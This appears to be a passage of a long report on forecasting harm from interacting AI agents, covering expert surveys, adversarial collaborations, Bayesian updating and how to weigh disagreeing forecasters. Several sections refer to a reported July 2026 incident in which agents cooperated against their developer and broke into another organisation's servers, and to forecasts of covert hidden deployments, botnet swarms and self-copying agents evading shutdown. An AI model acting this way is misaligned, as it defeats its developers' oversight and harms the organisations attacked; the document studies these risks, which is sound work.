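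The danger of a 50 per cent success rate also depends on the type of harm. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each try, failed tries have no consequences, and the tries are independent. If ten agents try once each, the chance that at least one gets in is 99.9 per cent. But an agent that must take ten steps unnoticed, with a 50 per cent chance of going unnoticed at each step, will stay hidden throughout only about once in a thousand attempts. Unreliable agents are therefore already a threat where one success is enough, while a long secret operation needs much greater reliability. Adding agents makes the first kind of harm more likely but can make the second harder to carry out, because each extra agent is another chance of discovery.

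### Two forecasts with dates

Amodei's forecast that in six to twelve months a swarm could be able to seize the internet concerns an attack that spreads from machine to machine. The full sentence, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*, adds that the swarm would do this "with a persistent botnet", a network of computers that an attacker controls through malicious software, usually without their owners' knowledge. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September 2026, so the period runs from March to September 2027. Press reports sometimes shortened the range. Franzen, for example, wrote "within half a year" in the opening paragraph, although the headline gave the full range.

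If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will be able to handle tasks about three to ten times as long in that period as they could when Amodei wrote. The July agents reached 41 of one company's servers, and the trend does not establish that this improvement, though large, would enable such a group to reach the whole internet.

Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported that experts doubted the scenario was feasible. Ortutay found that some experts thought the internet was too divided for bots to overrun. Both reports are about a takeover of the whole internet, but an attack could be very damaging without coming close to that. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 a faulty update from a single cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. No AI was involved, and nobody controlled the internet. The outage happened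 because many organisations relied on the same supplier, a weakness that malicious agents could also exploit.

Cotra's forecast is narrower. She thinks that in six months it could be feasible for AI agents to run a covert deployment inside an AI company, operating on the company's own computers without its staff knowing. This could happen without any harm outside the company, but agents that could keep hidden copies running would be much harder to shut down than the July group was.

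Both statements are about what agents could do. Neither gives a probability that they will do it, so neither implies that serious harm is likely within a year. A company could test Cotra's claim by asking agents to set up a hidden operation and checking whether its security team finds it. This is a better test than waiting for news, since a successful operation would go unreported. Amodei's claim is hard to test at full scale, but researchers could measure parts of it on isolated networks, such as how quickly a group of agents spreads between well-defended machines.

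### The case for slow change

The main alternative to these forecasts is that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, although they regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so patients will not get cures as fast as AI finds candidates.

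They do not treat such bottlenecks as fixed. They criticise people who point to clinical trials and end the discussion there, and ask whether institutions could speed up testing without defeating its purpose. Their forecast is therefore less reassuring than it may sound, because removing a bottleneck to AI's benefits could also bring forward harms that depend on wide use.

They also argue that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. The METR and Epoch AI results support this argument. A business that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers or manage a warehouse needs it to show judgement as well as write code, and may reasonably wait until agents can.

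Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect harm from some agent-interaction risks to come later. Price collusion between shopping agents costs customers little until agents set many prices. In the calculation that divided Ruth and Daniel, slow adoption keeps the share of spending that agents price, a, close to Daniel's 5 per cent. Similarly, a chain of failures among agents in hospitals or banks cannot happen until those institutions connect them. Slow adoption also gives companies time to find faults while the stakes are low.

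### Agents that nobody has adopted

The argument applies much less to agents that cause harm before other organisations adopt them. Nearly all of the July agents ran on an unreleased model. Hugging Face had not bought them, connected them to anything or agreed to the test. Its caution about new technology could not have slowed them down, because only the organisation that built the agents needed to adopt them. AI companies are also likely to be the quickest to use new models, often in large numbers and with access to powerful computers.

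Attackers can also adopt new tools quickly. A criminal group does not need a regulator's approval or a year of staff training, and it can accept a tool that fails most of the time if the failures do it little harm. A hospital, by contrast, may take years to replace its software. Slow adoption by defenders could then increase the risk, because attackers would have the new tools first. According to Ortutay, more powerful models will undoubtedly make AI-powered cyberattacks more likely in the near future, whatever one thinks of a takeover of the internet.

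Bottlenecks limit AI's harms as well as its benefits. A group of escaped agents needs computers to run on, a way to pay for or steal them, and enough secrecy to keep them. Thickstun's doubts about runaway copies rest on the need for computers. These limits depend on hardware and security, so they don't tighten just because schools and law firms are slow to buy AI.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that would still work if some models were badly aligned or in the wrong hands, including better ways for society to withstand attacks. Their dispute with Amodei is therefore partly about which harm each side has in mind. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a rapid wave of failures will spread across the economy, but a weak reason to doubt that another incident like the one in July will happen.

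### How well forecasters have done

Past forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity that also included questions about nearer-term events. Its superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its specialists gave 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

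One such miss proves little by itself, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3 per cent chance should still happen about once in 43 cases. But both groups had thought the result unlikely, and the specialists gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

Cotra's forecast may have been more accurate than the title of her post suggests. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60 per cent chance that the figure would fall between about 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. Yet the 27 hours METR reported in November is close to her original median. METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable,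 and she may still have been too cautious about the tasks she had in mind. In March she also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even at the fast doubling rate, horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the lower figure to the higher one.

The AI Futures Project, which published the much-discussed scenario *AI 2027*, was also surprised. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that most of the speed-up came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that outcome a less than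 4 per cent chance. They now think AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the team member with the shortest timeline had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

This large revision depends heavily on one report about one company. METR notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that it had found most informative, and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also have no firm explanation of why their model failed. One of their new forecasts keeps only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, which gives a median date of February 2027. If the model was wrong about how progress works,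 choosing its most surprising runs does not correct the error. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the broad conclusion does not depend on that method alone. But most of these extrapolations also start from recent data about AI companies.

Sceptics have a mixed record too. Kapoor and Narayanan have conceded that they expected AI companies to take better precautions than the companies took. But Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

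Almost all of this forecasting record concerns what AI can do. Someone who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics should probably expect capable agents sooner, but may still be right that such agents seldom do serious damage together. Hardly anyone made precise forecasts about harm from groups of agents, so there is little basis for saying which side predicted it better.

### Asking 272 experts

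*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to that question because it asked about harm directly and listed multi-agent risks separately. It is a Delphi study, a multi-round survey in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

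The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those on which they said they had relevant knowledge. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Five years also counts as near-term here.

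"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. With no new precautions, the average probability of such an outcome was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, it stayed above 10 per cent for five of them and above 5 per cent for all 24.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
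|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Multi-agent risks | above 5% | between 5% and 10% |

The text of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* does not give an exact percentage for multi-agent risks. With precautions, the experts' average estimate must lie between 5 and 10 per cent, because every risk stayed above 5 per cent and multi-agent risks are not among the five that stayed above 10. They are also not among the five most severe risks without new precautions. The experts thus took catastrophic harm from interacting agents seriously, but were more worried about several other risks.

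The experts saw a definition close to Hammond and colleagues' account, and 109 of them said they had relevant knowledge, more than for most of the risks. One worried less about a single very capable system suddenly emerging than about many systems that divide up work and act faster than people can oversee them. Another thought developers could handle much of the danger with existing remedies, such as controls on deployed systems to stop groups of agents from coordinating cyberattacks.

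A third comment shows how loosely some experts read the categories. The expert listed item 7.6, the study's number for multi-agent risks, under the title "Ineffective alignment of AI with human values and goals", which is closer to a different item. The expert then described agents with conflicting goals, but a figure for multi-agent risks may still include some worry about misaligned AI in general.

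### What the percentages mean

The threshold for catastrophe, a loss of 100 billion dollars, is lower than the word suggests. It is roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output. Ruth's shopping agents, which overcharge customers by 20 billion dollars a year, would reach it in five years without injuring anyone. The researchers raised the threshold from 10 billion dollars after pilot tests because some of the risks already cost more than that in a year. The scale also puts 100 billion dollars at the same level as a million deaths, or 100,000 dollars a life, which is far less than regulators in rich countries usually assume when they weigh safety rules. An expert who gives "catastrophe" a probability of 8 per cent may be thinking of financial losses alone or of mass deaths, and the average estimate does not distinguish between them.

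Averages can also hide disagreement. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and the tenth expert puts it at 60 per cent, the mean is 7.8 per cent, although nine of them think it much less likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports means and says that experts differed most about the extreme outcomes, so a figure such as 8 per cent should not be read as the typical expert's view.

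People who join a survey about AI risks are probably more worried than those who ignore it. The team could track responses among 826 experts it invited directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Others volunteered through a public form. Experts then chose which risks to rate, so the figures for multi-agent risks come from people who consider the subject part of their field. They may know more about it than others, but they are also more likely to have chosen the field because it worried them.

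The categories also overlap, so the figures should not be added up. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but only 10 per cent if all 18 described the same catastrophe. The study warns against inferring any such total, because the experts did not estimate it. A cyberattack by a group of misaligned agents could count under at least four headings, so nobody can tell how much of the multi-agent figure is already included in the others.

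The survey's last round also ended about eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. Experts who answered today would know that hundreds of agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes, which would presumably raise their estimates. But they would also know that the resulting damage was far less than 100 billion dollars. The survey would be worth repeating just to learn which of these facts affected their estimates more.

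### Why forecasting tournaments give lower figures

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. A figure of 10 per cent is about 30 to 1,000 times as high, so the two groups seem at first to disagree widely.

Much of the gap could come from how the studies defined a catastrophe. One of the tournaments counted only events that killed more than 800 million people, while the Delphi study's threshold was one million. If each tenfold increase in deaths made a catastrophe three times rarer (an invented figure), raising the threshold from one million to 800 million would make it about 24 times rarer. A 10 per cent probability would fall to 0.4 per cent, close to the top of the tournament range. The Delphi study also counted financial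 losses, which could account for more of the gap.

The rest of the gap probably comes from who answered. The Delphi team chose specialists because few general forecasters know enough to tell 24 AI risks apart, but it acknowledges that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The olympiad result shows that the lower forecast isn't always more accurate, but it is weak evidence that specialists are right about catastrophes, which are a different kind of event and much harder to check.

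The team also compared its results with a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about whether AI would cause a thousand deaths or 200 billion dollars in losses. It found them consistent "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, since forecasts of 2 per cent and 20 per cent would count as consistent by that standard, and a policymaker would treat them very differently.

The middle of the Delphi scale may be more useful than the top for the dispute over near-term harm. Its "severe" level includes losses from $100 million to $10 billion, and the billions in losses that Amodei warned of would mostly fall there. "Substantial", one level below, covers losses from $1 million to $100 million, or up to 99 casualties. The experts' median scores clustered around this level. Many of them therefore expected real damage by 2030 but did not think a catastrophe was the most likely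 outcome. Their view differs from both the warnings of an imminent takeover and the claim that the danger is hypothetical.

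## Why informed researchers disagree and how to weigh their views

Two people can read the same experiments, incident reports and forecasts and still give very different probabilities of serious harm. They may start with different expectations, trust different kinds of evidence, or mean different things by "catastrophe". Their employers and friends can also influence which arguments they hear. It helps to separate these causes because more evidence can bring people's expectations closer together but won't resolve a disagreement about what "catastrophe" means.

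### One incident and two starting points

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, and a prior is their credence before considering a particular piece of evidence. Suppose that Daniel, who expected shopping agents to do little damage, has a prior of 2 per cent that interacting agents will cause a catastrophe within five years, and that Ruth has a prior of 40 per cent. These figures, like the others in the example, are illustrative.

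Then a group of agents breaks into a company, as happened in July 2026. How far this should move Daniel and Ruth depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose both think that such a break-in had a 50 per cent chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 10 per cent chance if none is. The ratio is then 5. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is

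new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Daniel's odds go from 2/98 to 10/98, which is a probability of about 9 per cent. Ruth's go from 40/60 to 200/60, or 77 per cent.

Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet their estimates are now 68 percentage points apart, up from 38. More evidence of this kind would eventually bring their estimates closer. After three such incidents, Daniel would be at 72 per cent and Ruth at 99. But that calculation is valid only if the incidents are independent, and those of summer 2026 were not.

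Now suppose Daniel reads the break-in as an engineering failure, as the critics of OpenAI's security did. He thinks careless testing would produce such an incident about a third of the time even if no catastrophe is coming. His likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and his credence rises only from 2 to 3 per cent. He would need ten independent incidents to pass 50 per cent, rather than the three he needed before. The argument about negligence is therefore partly about how often carelessness alone leads to break-ins like this one, which researchers could try to estimate.

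The rule also applies when nothing happens. On Ruth's figures, a period without a break-in has a likelihood ratio of 50/90, or 0.56, and should lower her credence from 40 to 27 per cent. Someone who becomes more worried after every incident should also become less worried after quiet periods.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could close a gap like this. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the test, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would change their minds. It dealt with AI in general, not specifically with interacting agents.

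Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists, and all eleven had given AI less than a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project.

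The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

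The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Even these small changes overstate the effect of the discussions, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the two groups disagreed, since each could summarise most of the other's best arguments. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics themselves argued that humanity would die out only if many things went wrong. The groups disagreed about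 which outcome needed explaining, which is close to saying that they had different priors.

Such stubbornness is common in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said there was no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

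A public debate might have gone worse. In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to one about AI, but Pinker declined because he thought such events were confrontational. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but also called Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable.

### How the gap depends on the question

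The two groups were far apart on existential catastrophe but much closer on some other questions:

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
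| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |

Much of the disagreement was thus about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Many sceptics also found their own risk forecasts worryingly high, and one said that even 1 per cent was a high risk.

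A newer survey shows how much the size of the harm matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause 100 billion dollars in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters, who are usually more sceptical. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a crude estimate of 16 to 18 per cent by 2031.

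The same panel's experts gave only a 0.3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that kills a tenth of humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Two people can seem to disagree when one quotes the earlier figure and the other quotes this one, even though both are describing the same experts. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) likewise separates AI safety from AI doom, and a person can take AI safety seriously while rejecting predictions of doom.

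None of these questions was specifically about interacting agents. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A single AI system could cause either, so the figures are at best an upper limit on the risk from groups of agents.

### What would change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change one side's mind about the main claim. The participants and organisers of the 2023 project proposed about 250 cruxes, most about events by 2030, and collected forecasts on the most promising ones.

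One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant thought this 25 per cent likely, and the median sceptic 1 per cent. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's probability of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe would depend little on the result, at 25 per cent after a positive finding and 23 per cent after a negative one.

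Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to this question would on average shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, a reduction of only about 5 per cent. Few other questions would shrink it more. The July attack is relevant to this question but does not settle it, because although the agents got into other organisations' computers, many were shut down.

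The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would drop from 25 to 2 per cent, while the median sceptic's would not change. Sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect their views.

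That difference may come from the positions themselves rather than from temperament. Another commenter said that sceptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before, while anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why the future will differ. A third replied that this explains why the arguments are long but does not make them more reliable. Both comments seem right.

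For both sceptics and concerned participants, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic's would not change. These responses could reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected people they trusted to change their minds only for good reason.

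Participants sometimes disagreed even about whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower the estimated risk. One question was about two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said these events would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37 per cent. In a longer exercise, the figure was 17 per cent, which was lower than if no such events occurred. Early disasters might be a sign of worse to come, but they might also frighten governments into acting.

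People can also imagine different events when they read the same words, such as "an AI has resisted being switched off". Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture one that only technically meets the definition. This is the same choice Daniel had between a ratio of 5 and a ratio of 1.5, except that people make it before the event.

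### What has happened since 2023

Most of the cruxes will not resolve until 2030, but some earlier forecasts by the sceptics' peers can already be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament in which the sceptics took part. On four measures of AI progress, including the mathematics olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while specialists had given them 24.6 per cent.

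Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because specialists had been even more overoptimistic than superforecasters about green technology. Accuracy on these questions also did not correlate with high or low estimates of long-term risk. Being right about AI benchmarks is therefore not yet a reason to give a person's forecasts of disasters extra weight.

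Evidence continues to suggest that most forecasters underestimate progress in AI capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. A forecaster would have done well by allowing six to 18 months for events that company leaders expected in six. Todd says his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

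For example, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. This happened in September 2026. By the previous spring, experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

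### Default scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams defends giving dramatic predictions about AI a low initial probability, but warns sceptics not to rely on this too much. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) discusses the prediction that within a few years AI will automate its own development, become far more capable than any human and transform the world very quickly. This is a bigger claim than that interacting agents pose risks. One reason he gives for doubting it is what he calls default scepticism, the view that crazy things rarely happen, so anyone who predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence.

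Williams sees two limits to scepticism of this kind. He knows of no decisive sceptical argument, so sceptics must allow that the other side may be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments concern only the speed and scale of change, giving reasons to expect it to be slower and more uneven but not to doubt its direction.

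How much default scepticism helps Daniel depends on what he means by catastrophe. No technology has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, so a very low prior for that is reasonable. Expensive failures of connected systems, such as the 2010 flash crash and the faulty software update of 2024, are much more common, so a 2 per cent prior for a loss of 100 billion dollars is harder to justify than the same prior for mass death.

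Being right about the direction of the technology may also be less useful than it sounds, because harm from interacting agents depends on the technology's effects on society as well. Williams mentions a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, that has held up surprisingly well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) agree that its predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but say that its predictions about effects on society were mostly wrong even in direction, and that Kokotajlo conceded this.

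### Incentives and expertise

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) distrusts very high estimates, such as an 80 per cent chance of doom by 2070, partly because people are more likely to discover and pass on some arguments than others. If worried people are more likely to study the subject, the case for danger can have more authors and be better written than the case against it, even if the evidence is evenly balanced. Sempere still considers the risk important.

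A commenter on the adversarial collaboration added that AI safety researchers have more at stake personally, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 per cent. But sceptics in business also have plenty at stake. Jensen Huang, who plays down the danger, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies. Amodei both sells AI and warns about it, so he could have a motive to exaggerate the danger or to understate it. Such motives are a reason to check people's claims, but they don't show that the claims are false.

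Expertise is also hard to weigh. Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, objects to appeals to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of its dangers. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Cantrill argues that Hinton was wrong because he did not know how much radiologists do besides reading images, and that knowing how a neural network learns does not make someone an authority on hospitals or the future of humanity.

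Nobody, sceptics included, is an expert on the whole of agent-interaction risk. A security engineer may know how quickly an attack could spread but not how many shops will let agents set prices, and the opposite may be true of an economist. It makes more sense to ask each of them about the part they know than to decide whose overall probability to trust.

### Whether the probabilities are worth having

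In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI existential risk give speculation a false appearance of precision. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither a record of similar events nor an established theory, so they rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that concrete evidence may arrive too late, but say that governments have to set priorities and already give little attention to other speculative risks, such as alien invasion.

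The existing data may describe the wrong systems. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on deaths from AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology.

Waiting for the outcome will not help much either. If five years pass without a catastrophe, that will be only weak evidence for Daniel's view over Ruth's, because he gave that outcome a probability of 98 per cent and she gave it 60 per cent, a ratio of about 1.6.

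*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that numerical forecasts make forecasters accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. It also recommends using them alongside other tools, such as scenario planning. The accountability argument is good for questions that resolve soon but weaker for catastrophes, because forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament had no clear connection with their views on long-term risk.

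In a harsher reply, the podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Kapoor and Narayanan of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of confidence, which people can have even about events that have never happened. This answers the charge that the probabilities are meaningless, but it does not make them reliable. Ruth's 40 per cent could be sincere and still be a poor basis for a law.

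A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, where the essay appeared, raised a better objection. Narayanan and Kapoor had also said that restrictive policies were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and the reader asked how anyone could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that governments should prefer policies that help under a wide range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to also be adequate if the risk is high.

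On balance, the criticism is right that no particular figure should be treated as a measurement. It is a weaker objection to calculations like Daniel and Ruth's, which are meant to find which assumption explains a disagreement.

### When equals disagree

Philosophers have a simpler version of the problem. Two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, while the other gets $45. They are equally good at arithmetic and have seen the same bill. David Christensen, who made this example well known, argues that both should become much less confident in their own answers and treat the two as about equally likely.

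Adam Elga defends a general principle called the equal weight view, which holds that you should give the conclusion of someone as well informed and capable as you are as much weight as your own. He argues that if you could dismiss their conclusion just because it differs from yours, you could decide after a series of disagreements that you are the better judge, without checking any answers.

Thomas Kelly disagrees. On his total evidence view, what you should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on what other people think of it. Suppose one researcher reads Huang and colleagues' pricing test, which ran each prompt five times, and becomes 90 per cent sure that personas cause collusion. An equally qualified colleague says 50 per cent. Splitting the difference gives 70, but that still gives weight to the first researcher's 90, which five runs per prompt cannot justify.

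Kelly's view is hard to apply because both sides usually believe they have followed the evidence. Friends who disagree about a bill can check it with a calculator, and researchers can check whether five runs are enough. But researchers have no similar way to check a hunch about how society will react to a wave of agent attacks. It therefore seems sensible to follow Kelly where someone can find the error, and to give opponents' views nearly equal weight on other judgements.

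The equal-weight view still requires a way to decide who counts as an equal. Elga thought it would require people to change their views less in disputes such as the one over abortion, because opposing sides disagree about so many related questions that they do not regard each other as equally good judges. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration behaved similarly, learning most from the opinions of people like themselves. But this standard lets anyone avoid giving opponents equal weight by disagreeing with them about enough things. A fairer test uses questions that both sides accept beforehand. On the resolved questions of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists were nearly equal in accuracy.

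*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's theorem that ideally rational people with identical priors cannot disagree if each one's credence, and everyone's rationality, is common knowledge among them. Real people rarely meet these conditions, and the assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful. Daniel and Ruth can tell each other everything they know and still disagree because they started with different priors.

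### Opinions that share a source

Counting the researchers who hold a view is misleading if they have all read the same document. Suppose Daniel, whose credence is still 2 per cent, hears from two colleagues who each assign a likelihood ratio of 5 to the evidence they have seen. If they studied separate, independent incidents, he should multiply the ratios to get 25, which raises his credence to 34 per cent. If both studied the same incident, the ratio is still 5 and his credence should rise only to 9 per cent.

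Statisticians have a formula for averages of opinions whose errors are correlated. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, then n opinions are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent experts, and even a thousand are worth only about two.

Shared sources are common on both sides. Almost everyone who discusses what the July agents were thinking depends on the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who relied on records that OpenAI chose. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration came partly from one network of researchers. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who share a habit of giving a lot of weight to how often similar things have happened.

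Forecasts by AI models have the same problem. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well this carries over to less traditional ones. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. Their median estimate was 0.47 per cent, close to the human experts' 0.3 per cent. This agreement is less impressive because the models had learned from a great deal of human writing about AI risk.

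### Combining 2 per cent and 40 per cent

Suppose a funder regards Daniel and Ruth as equals, with priors of 2 and 40 per cent, and needs one number. The simple average is 21 per cent. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

√(2/98 × 40/60) ≈ 0.117

Odds of 0.117 correspond to a probability of about 10 per cent, roughly half the simple average. For a weighted average to be that low, the funder would have to give Daniel's estimate more than three times as much weight as Ruth's.

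The simple average is appropriate if one of them is right and the funder cannot tell which. If a coin toss decided whether the true chance was 2 or 40 per cent, the overall chance would be 21 per cent. The geometric mean is appropriate if both are making noisy estimates of the same quantity and tend to be too high or too low by some factor.

The geometric mean is also more sensitive to extreme confidence. If Daniel said one in a million instead of 2 per cent, the simple average would fall only from 21 to 20 per cent, but the geometric mean would fall from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration began with an even lower forecast, one in a billion. For that project's final medians of 0.12 and 20 per cent, the simple average is about 10 per cent and the geometric mean is 1.7 per cent.

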